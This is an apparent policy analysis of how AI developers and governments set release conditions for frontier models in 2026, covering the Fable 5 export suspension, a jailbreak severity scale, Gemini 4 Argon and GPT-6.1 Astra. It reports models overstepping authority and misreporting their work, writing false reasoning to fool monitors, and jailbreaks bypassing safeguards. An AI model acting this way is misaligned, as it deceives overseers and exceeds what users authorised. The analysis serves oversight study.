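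He gave a little more detail in his letter of 26 June, writing that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", that his department had evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong people, and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He reserved the right to change the terms or the list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) said it was still unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns. On 30 June he told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

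Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from anonymous officials. One blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the reported problem and said its conduct had damaged trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. A person familiar with the calls said the company had dismissed the concerns. A source close to Anthropic disputed this, saying that officials gave no details in the first call and asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

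If the officials' account is right, Lutnick was responding partly to Anthropic's attitude. A company's willingness to fix faults is relevant to how safe its next release will be, but it is not evidence of how dangerous this fault was.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, gave a House committee a more technical justification. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He also said that no other department had formally reviewed the order or was required to. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

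### How serious was the finding?

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models tested could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models.

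Fox Business reported the much more serious claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. No public evidence supports this claim. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who discussed parts of the report publicly, doubts that the finding was a real jailbreak (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little or nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have produced, because it covered only tasks that weaker models can also do, and nobody tried harder ones. Anthropic also had a strong incentive to find its own product safe. If an official knew only that strangers had bypassed a safeguard on a model its developer had recently called too dangerous to release, the official had some reason to act before learning more.

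Anthropic said the bypass got through only to requests in its safety margin, which were probably harmless but blocked as a precaution, and not to the more dangerous ones. This mostly fits the evidence. But in July Anthropic put exploit development in the high-risk group that Fable 5 was meant to block, and the one piece of exploit code seems to belong there, even though far weaker models could write it.

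The safety margin also makes a simple count of jailbreaks misleading. Suppose one developer blocks only requests for ransomware, and another also blocks questions about old software flaws that have been fixed. A trick that gets the second model to answer one of those questions counts as a jailbreak, even though the first model would answer without any trick. If governments suspended models because someone had found a jailbreak, the more cautious developer would be more likely to have its model suspended. Anthropic warned that applying such a standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

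### What was enough for Fable 5 to return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and said it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It said that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gave the figure as 99.9%. An attacker making 100 independent attempts would have about a 10% chance of getting past the classifier at least once at that rate, compared with 63% at 99%. Both block rates cover only the reported technique, so they don't show how well Fable 5 would resist others.

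CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". This judgement helps justify the model's return but makes the suspension harder to understand. Kessler had said that the department assesses such risks at CAISI. If CAISI's testers thought well of the original safeguards, the new classifier cannot have turned an inadequate system into an adequate one. CAISI may have reached this view only during the talks, after officials had acted.

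The company also made promises about future models. It would give government testers earlier access to any model that materially advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, and would assign technical staff to help them. It would tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and let officials test the fixes. It also offered computing power for government research. These promises may have restored some trust, but they did not make Fable 5 itself harder to misuse.

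Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No federal law required a developer to get such approval. He did not say what the model had to achieve for approval, so outsiders could check the government's release condition no better than Anthropic's own.

The settlement made Fable 5 less useful for some legitimate work. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This was hard to avoid because Anthropic itself described the behaviour in the report as routine defensive work, and a classifier that blocked it would also block people doing that work. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users soon complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding tasks and refused basic biology questions. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) gives a first-hand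 example in which a request for Fable 5 to find recent research on jailbreaks was handed over to Opus 4.8.

### A scale for measuring jailbreaks

Officials and Anthropic had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale meant to supply one. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Software companies already use a similar system, CVSS, to score flaws in ordinary programs from 0 to 10.

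Its four measures are capability gain over existing tools, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. The top score for capability gain is for expert-level output or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero for breadth. Ease of weaponization depends partly on how much skill with AI models an attacker needs. A jailbreak gets full marks for discoverability if it is public, and zero if it took months of specialist work or a trusted tester has kept it confidential.

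Suppose someone posts a prompt that makes Fable 5 list the outdated programs running on any company's website, which free scanning tools already do. Suppose someone else posts one that makes it find unknown flaws in banking, hospital and telephone software and write a working attack on each.

| | Listing outdated programs | Finding and attacking unknown flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because free tools do the same | Top score |
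| Breadth | High, since it works on any website | Top score |
| Ease of weaponization | High, since it works first time | Top score, if it works first time |
| Discoverability | Full marks, because it is public | Full marks, because it is public |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The first prompt scores well on three of the four measures, but a zero for capability gain ends the calculation. If a tester had found the second prompt after months of work and told only Anthropic, its discoverability score would be zero and its total would be lower. Reviewers could still raise the level, for instance if no quick fix was possible. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off safe behaviour across many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, and a harmless database example from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

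If Anthropic is right that older public models could produce the same results, Amazon's finding would probably also be rated CJS-0, or informational, even though the jailbreak took Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks. That rating may be correct, but Anthropic was a party to the dispute and wrote the scale afterwards. Someone who suspected that the technique could do more than the report showed would want reviewers to score its potential, which they could do only after further attacks.

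The scale also does not set a level at which a developer should withdraw a model or a government should step in, though Anthropic promised to begin putting preliminary protections in place at once for the most severe jailbreaks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that the government reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and match the response to the severity, from a simple repair to cutting off public access. It would also count whether a jailbreak keeps working throughout a long task in which the model acts on its own, which is not one of Anthropic's four measures.

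Resilient Cyber objects that the scale ignores where the model is running. The same jailbreak is a minor nuisance in a customer service chatbot but an emergency in a model that controls a company's servers. The writer also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies being judged, and would like it merged with a broader scoring system from OWASP, a software security non-profit. He is a founding member of that project, so he isn't neutral about who should host the scale, but software makers would face the same suspicion if they graded their own flaws.

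Anthropic was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In August Barton-Cooper and Gleave supported it and urged other developers to join, but said a shared framework was only beginning to emerge. In late November Anthropic still called it an early draft. No other leading developer appears to have formally adopted it, and no government appears to have made it a standard. OWASP's system was at version 0.8 in the summer. In November the data company Scale AI described a different method, which scores the request and the answer separately (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*).

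### Does any rule set a bar for release?

AI safety regulation can require a developer to publish its safety plans, submit to an audit, or withhold a model. Only the last of these requirements makes a release condition legally binding.

| Rule | Publish or report | Be audited or tested | Keep a model back |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | No duty | Government tests by agreement | No duty |
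| White House accord, September 2026 | None reported | Outside auditors, by voluntary agreement | None reported |
| California's SB 53, in force | Safety framework, incidents within 15 days | No duty | Only as the company's own framework provides |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework, incidents within 72 hours | No duty | No general standard |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | No general standard |
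| EU code of practice | Reports to EU officials | Outside evaluation in many cases | If risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria |

Under the June executive order, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use. This is voluntary, but a company that has just seen a rival lose its main product may not feel free to decline. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". On the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Axios reported that OpenAI considered such reviews unsustainable.

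The White House accord, signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards might eventually include requirements for releasing a model, but the reported terms cover how companies supervise themselves.

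The state laws are mainly about openness, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups all three as transparency legislation. But New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). California's law also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a company that promised not to release a model without certain safeguards could break the law by releasing one without them, though it can avoid this by promising less.

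Illinois adds auditors, who can examine evidence the public never sees. Their usefulness for release decisions will depend on what the companies have promised. An auditor can establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but can hardly establish whether the developer "sufficiently minimized" a risk that nobody has measured. The Future of Life Institute's July assessment, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), found that the companies' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority. An earlier comparison of twelve companies, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), could not determine who held the final decision or a veto.

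The EU code comes closest to setting an actual standard for release. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and to release a model only if it meets them. METR (2025) wrote an example of the document a signatory might produce, based mainly on the code's safety chapter. In it, deciding whether the risks are acceptable is a separate step after identifying and analysing them. But each signatory chooses its own criteria, so although European officials can question a weak choice, they have no common figure to compare it with.

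### Was the export order legal?

The June directive was the only measure that forced a developer to withdraw a model, and its legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter could apply here only if an AI model was a controlled technology and letting someone use it over the internet counted as exporting it.

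Both ideas were new, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had it. The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to every foreign national.

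Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's best reply, that access to Fable 5 might amount to handing over the technology because a foreign company could copy the model through distillation. The essay draws a close comparison with ordinary software, where a skilled programmer can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code. The rules still do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. On that reasoning, the possibility of copying a model should not alone make every conversation with it an export.

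Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### Who should judge

Few people outside the administration defended how it made this decision. At Kessler's hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government was making policy through private letters to single companies. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, called the affair an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". In February, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to provide a model without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Because officials issued the June order privately and without stating reasons, Anthropic's supporters could not rule out hostility as a motive, though the earlier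 dispute does not show that it was one.

On the day it shut down Fable 5, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had described one form this might take, in which qualified outsiders would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks, subject to protections against favouritism. The testers could work for a public agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, or for private firms that the government licensed and inspected.

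In November Amodei went further in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. The power to block training matters because a model can do damage before its developer releases it, as OpenAI's research model did in July.

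David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to suit its established companies. Mandatory tests cost money, and Anthropic can afford them more easily than a start-up can. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* raises a related worry, that government review could leave only a small number of models able to reach the market. (Andrew Ng, whose company publishes that newsletter, sits on Amazon's board, as it discloses.)

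The computing-power threshold partly answers this objection because it would exempt small developers. Anthropic's behaviour in June also weakens the objection slightly. The company supported a blocking power in principle on the same day that such a power was used to suspend its newest product, when a firm interested only in its own sales might have opposed the idea altogether.

But regulatory capture can happen without bad motives. AI companies employ the people who know most about what makes a safeguard adequate, so a regulator with few experts of its own would probably borrow the companies' definitions, which could easily include the severity scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports, grade them against published criteria and tell every affected company, with specialists from outside the companies checking the results. CNAS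 proposes giving a similar job to CAISI and the National Security Agency. Either arrangement would make the grading less dependent on the developer whose model had failed, though government graders would be more exposed to political pressure.

Amodei's plan also does not define "unacceptable". Even if a law specified who decides, developers would not know what to aim for unless the law also set a measurable result.

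Having to wait for an outside assessment would also have prevented the government from acting on 12 June, three days after the launch. A delay of weeks might be disastrous if a jailbreak really did unlock all of a model's capabilities. A law could allow an immediate suspension that expired after, say, ten days unless an independent tester confirmed the danger. In June, that tester could have run Amazon's examples on Haiku 4.5 and the other public models, tried harder tasks on Fable 5, and published a verdict before the deadline.

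## Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Astra and models kept for internal use

In the last week of September 2026, OpenAI and Google each held back a new model, apparently without any government telling them to. OpenAI confirmed on Monday 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It was worried about what the model might do when given an innocent task. Two days later, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon but gave it only to vetted defenders against cyberattack, because it was worried about what other people might do with the model.

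### Thirteen days for Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced that Argon could find critical software flaws, confirm that they were real and repair them without human help, according to Zorz's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). An attacker needs the first two abilities. In one test, the security company Wiz had Argon probe live websites without seeing their source code, as an outside attacker would. Argon did better than another Google model, 3.8 Flash Cyber, at finding flaws and at producing evidence that someone could exploit them.

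Google already had a limited-access scheme for governments and trusted partners, the Fairwind Program, which Flynn (2026) introduced on 2 September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. On its *Fairwind Program* page, Google DeepMind also lists healthcare providers and telecommunications services as priorities and promises them "a critical head start". These defenders and Google's own teams were to get a version of Argon without cyber guardrails. Everyone else had to wait, with paying API customers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan next in line.

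Google's condition for release was stronger safeguards. Zorz reports that the company was still adjusting the guardrails in response to early testers, and strengthening protection against cyberattack and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse before the broad release. Teams inside and outside Google had already tested the safeguards by attacking them. This account identifies the harms and the kind of test, but gives no passing score. Google would judge the result itself. Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* notes that the company set no date for general release.

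It is debatable whether this was conditional non-release. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google would withhold the model from the public "for now", but Google's announcement, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), described it as "rolling out soon". If Google had already decided to release Argon unless testers found a serious problem, the restriction was closer to an ordinary test period. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for early access to new models, so some of the wait may have been for officials.

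The general release reportedly came on 13 October, 13 days after the announcement, compared with 63 days between Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5. The same day, Google published a post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) covers tests of whether the safeguards catch the requests they should and how well they resist jailbreaks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. It also covers outside testing and risks that were not part of the September condition, such as harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.

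Tests like these can show how strong the safeguards were in October, but not whether Google had met its September condition, because the company had not said how strong the safeguards needed to be. An outsider would need results from the same attacks on the safeguards at both dates to know what had changed in the 13 days between them. Anthropic provided a similar comparison when it ran one automated attacker against three of its models.

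Thirteen days is also a very short head start for defenders. On Commey's illustrative figures, a defender who needs six months on average to turn access into working protection would have about a 7% chance of finishing within 13 days. But the defenders' advantage could continue after general release, because they can use Argon without cyber guardrails and the public cannot. How long it lasts depends mainly on how well the public version resists jailbreaks.

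### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the week before the cancellation. GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (2026). But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had scored poorly on alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in order to finish a task, according to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026).

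Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to delete old files from a shared drive. The agent has no permission to open one folder, but it finds a colleague's password in a note, uses it, and deletes the files. It then reports that it has cleared the drive as requested. A classifier that looks for requests about malware or pathogens would not flag the manager's harmless request. Opening a folder and deleting a file are also ordinary actions. They were wrong here because nobody had authorised the agent to use that password, which the classifier cannot detect from the text.

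Passing the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, does not help either, because nothing in the request would trigger the handover. The safeguards that might help are mostly different from those Google was strengthening for Argon.

| Safeguard | Against a stranger who wants to attack a company | Against an agent that oversteps an honest request |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for dangerous requests | Can block the request | Usually finds nothing to block |
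| Vetting of users | Keeps many attackers out | Has little effect |
| Limits on which files and accounts the agent can reach | Have little effect if the attacker sets up the agent | Reduce the damage it can do |
| Monitor that can stop the model during a task | Can interrupt an attack | Can interrupt the agent if it knows what the user authorised |
| Further training | Teaches the model to refuse, though a jailbreak may get past this | Can reduce the behaviour, if the improvement holds outside the tests |

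Google uses some of the same protections. Zorz reports that Google's monitors watch Argon's reasoning and actions and stop the model when necessary. Google's safety report on Argon also assesses cheating and overreach, so the company was testing for the kind of fault that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

Deception and overreach are worse together than separately. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an agent oversteps its authority in 1% of tasks and hides this in 10% of those cases. In a million tasks, users would be unaware of 1,000 violations. If a new model oversteps in 2% of tasks and hides it in 30% of those cases, the number rises sixfold to 6,000, because the two rates multiply. Users also have fewer chances to notice that something has gone wrong when a model works for longer without help.

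The common suspicion that developers withhold models to advertise them is less plausible for GPT-6.1 Astra, because few customers want an agent that misreports its own work. The cancellation was therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI's tests could stop a launch, though it would have been stronger if OpenAI had not already been selling a new flagship. Jackson gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" and notes that it had recently paused developing other models over similar concerns.

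### A pass mark that outsiders could not see

OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company does not appear to have published the tests the model failed, its scores or the level it had to reach. "Quite" suggests a narrow failure, but without the scores nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model was slightly or much worse than its predecessor.

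OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not supply the missing standard, because its rules concern dangerous abilities and GPT-6.1 Astra's reported faults were in its behaviour.

The experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision but disagreed about what should happen next. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called it "great news" that a company would stop a release after poor test results. He noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. He took it to mean that asking a system to achieve a goal does not give it permission to do anything that might help achieve it. He wanted independent oversight of such decisions.

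Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that anyone was debating the decision, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is a persuasive argument for withholding a model known to be faulty, but it makes the standard for release look simpler than it is. Regulators and carmakers have agreed ways to test brakes, whereas OpenAI chose both the tests and the pass mark for its model. OpenAI was also already selling an imperfect model, GPT-6 Astra, which had overstepped more often than its predecessors in AISI's simulations.

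Baronchelli also pointed out that testing one agent at a time can miss dangers that appear when many agents interact. His group's research had found that the number of agents could change the outcome, so he worried that agents working together might amplify a failure to respect boundaries. He called this a real risk to the public, but acknowledged that the released information did not show how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm. He favoured slowing deployment while research continued.

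Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI for health at the University of Sheffield, disagreed about the remedy, saying that "slowing down AI development isn't the point" and calling for enforceable rules led by governments. Jackson similarly thought OpenAI had probably made the right decision but that a private company should not have been the one to make it. This objection would apply even if OpenAI's tests were excellent, because another company could get the same results from the same tests and release its model anyway.

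### Did GPT-6.2 Astra pass?

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). Since the company had refused to release a model that did not meet its standard, the release implied that GPT-6.2 Astra did. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparison of how both models scored against the pass mark on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

GPT-6.2 Astra might be GPT-6.1 Astra with further training to correct its faults, or a largely separate model. The version numbers are consistent with either. If OpenAI corrected the old model, the cancellation was in effect a delay of a few weeks while engineers worked to meet the condition. If OpenAI trained a different model, it replaced the product, and the faulty model never met the condition.

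OpenAI's bar, like Anthropic's condition for Mythos-class models, can be read as a requirement for whichever model it sold next. On that reading, OpenAI replaced the model and may also have met the condition, but it has not given outsiders a way to confirm that it did.

Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause, and he wanted evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. For example, an agent might learn not to use a password it finds in a test folder but still use one it finds in an email.

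A developer can also get a misleading pass by trying several models. Suppose, for illustration, that every candidate is equally prone to deception and each has a 20% chance of passing the tests by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 36% with two candidates and 67% with five, although none is safer than the others. Real successors usually differ from the models they replace, and there is no evidence that OpenAI chose GPT-6.2 Astra this way. The risk is still a reason to have an outside tester use tasks the developer has never seen, and to publish how many candidates failed before one passed.

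GPT-6.1 Astra would be a useful comparison in such a test. If the tester ran both models on the new tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra overstepped and misreported its actions much less often, the improvement would probably be real. OpenAI could give the tester access to the older model without releasing it to anyone else.

### The models that stay inside

On 24 November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the summary of their concerns in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026), rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had surprised researchers, and the models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some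 had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a false version to satisfy the people monitoring them. Several employees also thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

Employees who work with these models are best placed to notice such problems, but outsiders cannot check their accounts, and the employees disagreed. According to Axios, some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic's pause on the general release of new advanced models, which became public six days later, suggests that its leadership shared at least some of the concern.

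Keeping a model inside the company prevents most deliberate misuse by outsiders. It does much less to prevent accidents, because staff may give a model access that no customer would, such as to the company's source code and computer networks. OpenAI's research model IM1 had no public users when it broke into Hugging Face. Google was also giving its own teams the version of Argon without cyber guardrails.

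A model used internally is harder to supervise if its written reasoning is false. A monitor that reads this reasoning may catch a plan before the model acts on it. If the model writes a harmless explanation instead, the monitor has to rely on the model's actions, and by then some damage may have occurred. Restricting what the model can access still works, because it does not depend on the written reasoning being accurate.

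Withholding a model only partly protects it from theft. Outsiders can't distill it, and the company can keep the weights on fewer machines than it would need to serve the public. But thieves can still steal the weights, which become more valuable to them as the gap between the internal model and the best public one grows. The main gain from stealing a model already on sale is escaping its safeguards. A much stronger unreleased model also gives the thief abilities that most defenders have never had a chance to study.

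A company can also use a withheld model to build the next one. If the model doubled the pace of research, the company would make two years' progress in a year of withholding, while its public products did not improve. Google did not find that Argon significantly accelerated AI research as a whole, although it was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Anthropic, by contrast, told investors in November that it had met its own threshold for automated research. A deceptive model that writes training data or safety tests could pass faults on to its successor or make them harder to find. Amodei's proposed waiting period targets this internal use, which a ban on public release would not affect.

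Outsiders also learn less about a model kept for internal use. Independent groups such as FAR.AI can attack a public model without permission, but can study an internal one only if its developer invites them.

Anthropic's reply to Axios accepted much of this. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson said, adding that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. The spokesperson also said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. That reply is more about public access than use by OpenAI's own staff, though six days earlier the company had described separate safeguards for research and internal use. In these replies, neither company named a test that an internal model must pass before employees may use it, or a result that would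 make the company switch it off.

The News International mentions a possible compromise in which companies would build products for work or science on their strongest models without giving customers broad access to the models' abilities. A drug company might, for example, submit a protein and receive a list of suggested changes, but could not ask the model for anything else. This would make misuse harder and let the developer earn money from a model it was not willing to release. The model would still run on the developer's computers, so the developer would need the same protection against theft and against misbehaviour by the model.

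## How soon the withheld cyber capability appeared elsewhere, and with what safeguards

A developer controls who uses its own model, but not when a rival will release one that is just as good. Withholding a capability therefore keeps it from the public only until the developer or somebody else releases it, whichever happens first. The delay it buys is

delay = min(R, C) − D

Here D is the date the developer could have released the capability, R is the date it did, and C is the date a rival first released something comparable. If C is earlier than D, withholding does not delay the first release of such a capability. This was the case for OpenAI's Voice Engine, because start-ups already sold voice clones.

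For Mythos Preview, D is most naturally 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model and gave its partners access. The other dates depend on the level of access and on which rival models count as comparable.

| Level of access | First comparable release | Delay from 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Public service with safeguards | GPT-5.5 on 23 April, if it was comparable | 16 days |
| Public service with safeguards | Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, if GPT-5.5 was not | 63 days |
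| Downloadable weights | GLM-5.3 in late August, if it was comparable | Nearly 5 months |
| Downloadable weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, if GLM-5.3 was not | About 7 months |

GLM-5.3 comes from Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu. The release date for GPT-5.5 is from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

The starting date could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. Counting from then would add 42 days to every row. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* mentions a suspicion that Anthropic was short of computing power in the spring. If so, part of the delay was commercial, because the public would have had to wait even if the safeguards had been ready.

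Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, but a US government order soon took it offline until 1 July, 85 days after the April announcement. Fable 5 sends any cyber request it flags to another model, so the public got most of what a Mythos-class model could do, but not the cyberattack ability that had worried Anthropic. Because nobody could get that ability from Fable 5 without breaking its safeguards, the length of the delay for cyberattack depends on when rivals caught up.

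The months in the rows on downloadable weights measure how long attackers waited for a comparable model that no company could monitor. Anthropic had not proposed to publish Mythos Preview's weights, so nobody could have downloaded the model in April whatever the company decided about safeguards. The months would also measure what withholding achieved if a public Mythos Preview with Anthropic's April safeguards would have been almost as easy to misuse as a downloaded one. That is plausible, because Anthropic's automated red team later completed 73% of its short cyber tasks on Opus 4.7, which had the April safeguards.

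### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview compared

AISI, the UK institute, compared GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in April, when GPT-5.5 was already public. They effectively tied on AISI's expert-level tasks, such as taking apart an unfamiliar program to find a way in. GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time (±8.0 points) and Mythos Preview 68.6% (±8.7 points). AISI also tested both on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which included stealing passwords and moving between machines to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. The network had no human defenders or security monitoring.

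Some readers concluded that Anthropic was withholding something that anyone could already buy. The security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was generally available (Schneier 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*). AISI's testers had also defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards within hours, and OpenAI then changed them.

But AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version completed the simulated attack on the company network in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before. AISI now reported GPT-5.5's result on the company network as 3 of 10.

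Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two models were equally good, Mythos Preview would still lead by at least 6 to 3 almost one time in five, and by 3 to 0 about one time in ten. Both leads would occur together only about one time in fifty, so the newer version was probably better at long attacks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains why the models had looked equal. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview instead of the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Many of the tests were also too easy, so both models scored close to the maximum. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, including newer and harder ones, into one index and found that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the same trend.

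CAISI, the US government's testing centre, ran both models on two tests for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in the engine that runs web code in Chrome and scores how powerful an attack the model can build. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult hacking puzzles.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57.2% | 40.7% | 38.1% | 21.4% |
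| CTF-Archive | 65.6% | 70.5% | 48.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.5 was at least as good as Mythos Preview at the puzzles but much worse at turning a known flaw into a working attack. Sixteen days is therefore roughly how long it took for Mythos Preview's general hacking skill to appear elsewhere, but it is too short an estimate for the exploit writing that set the model apart.

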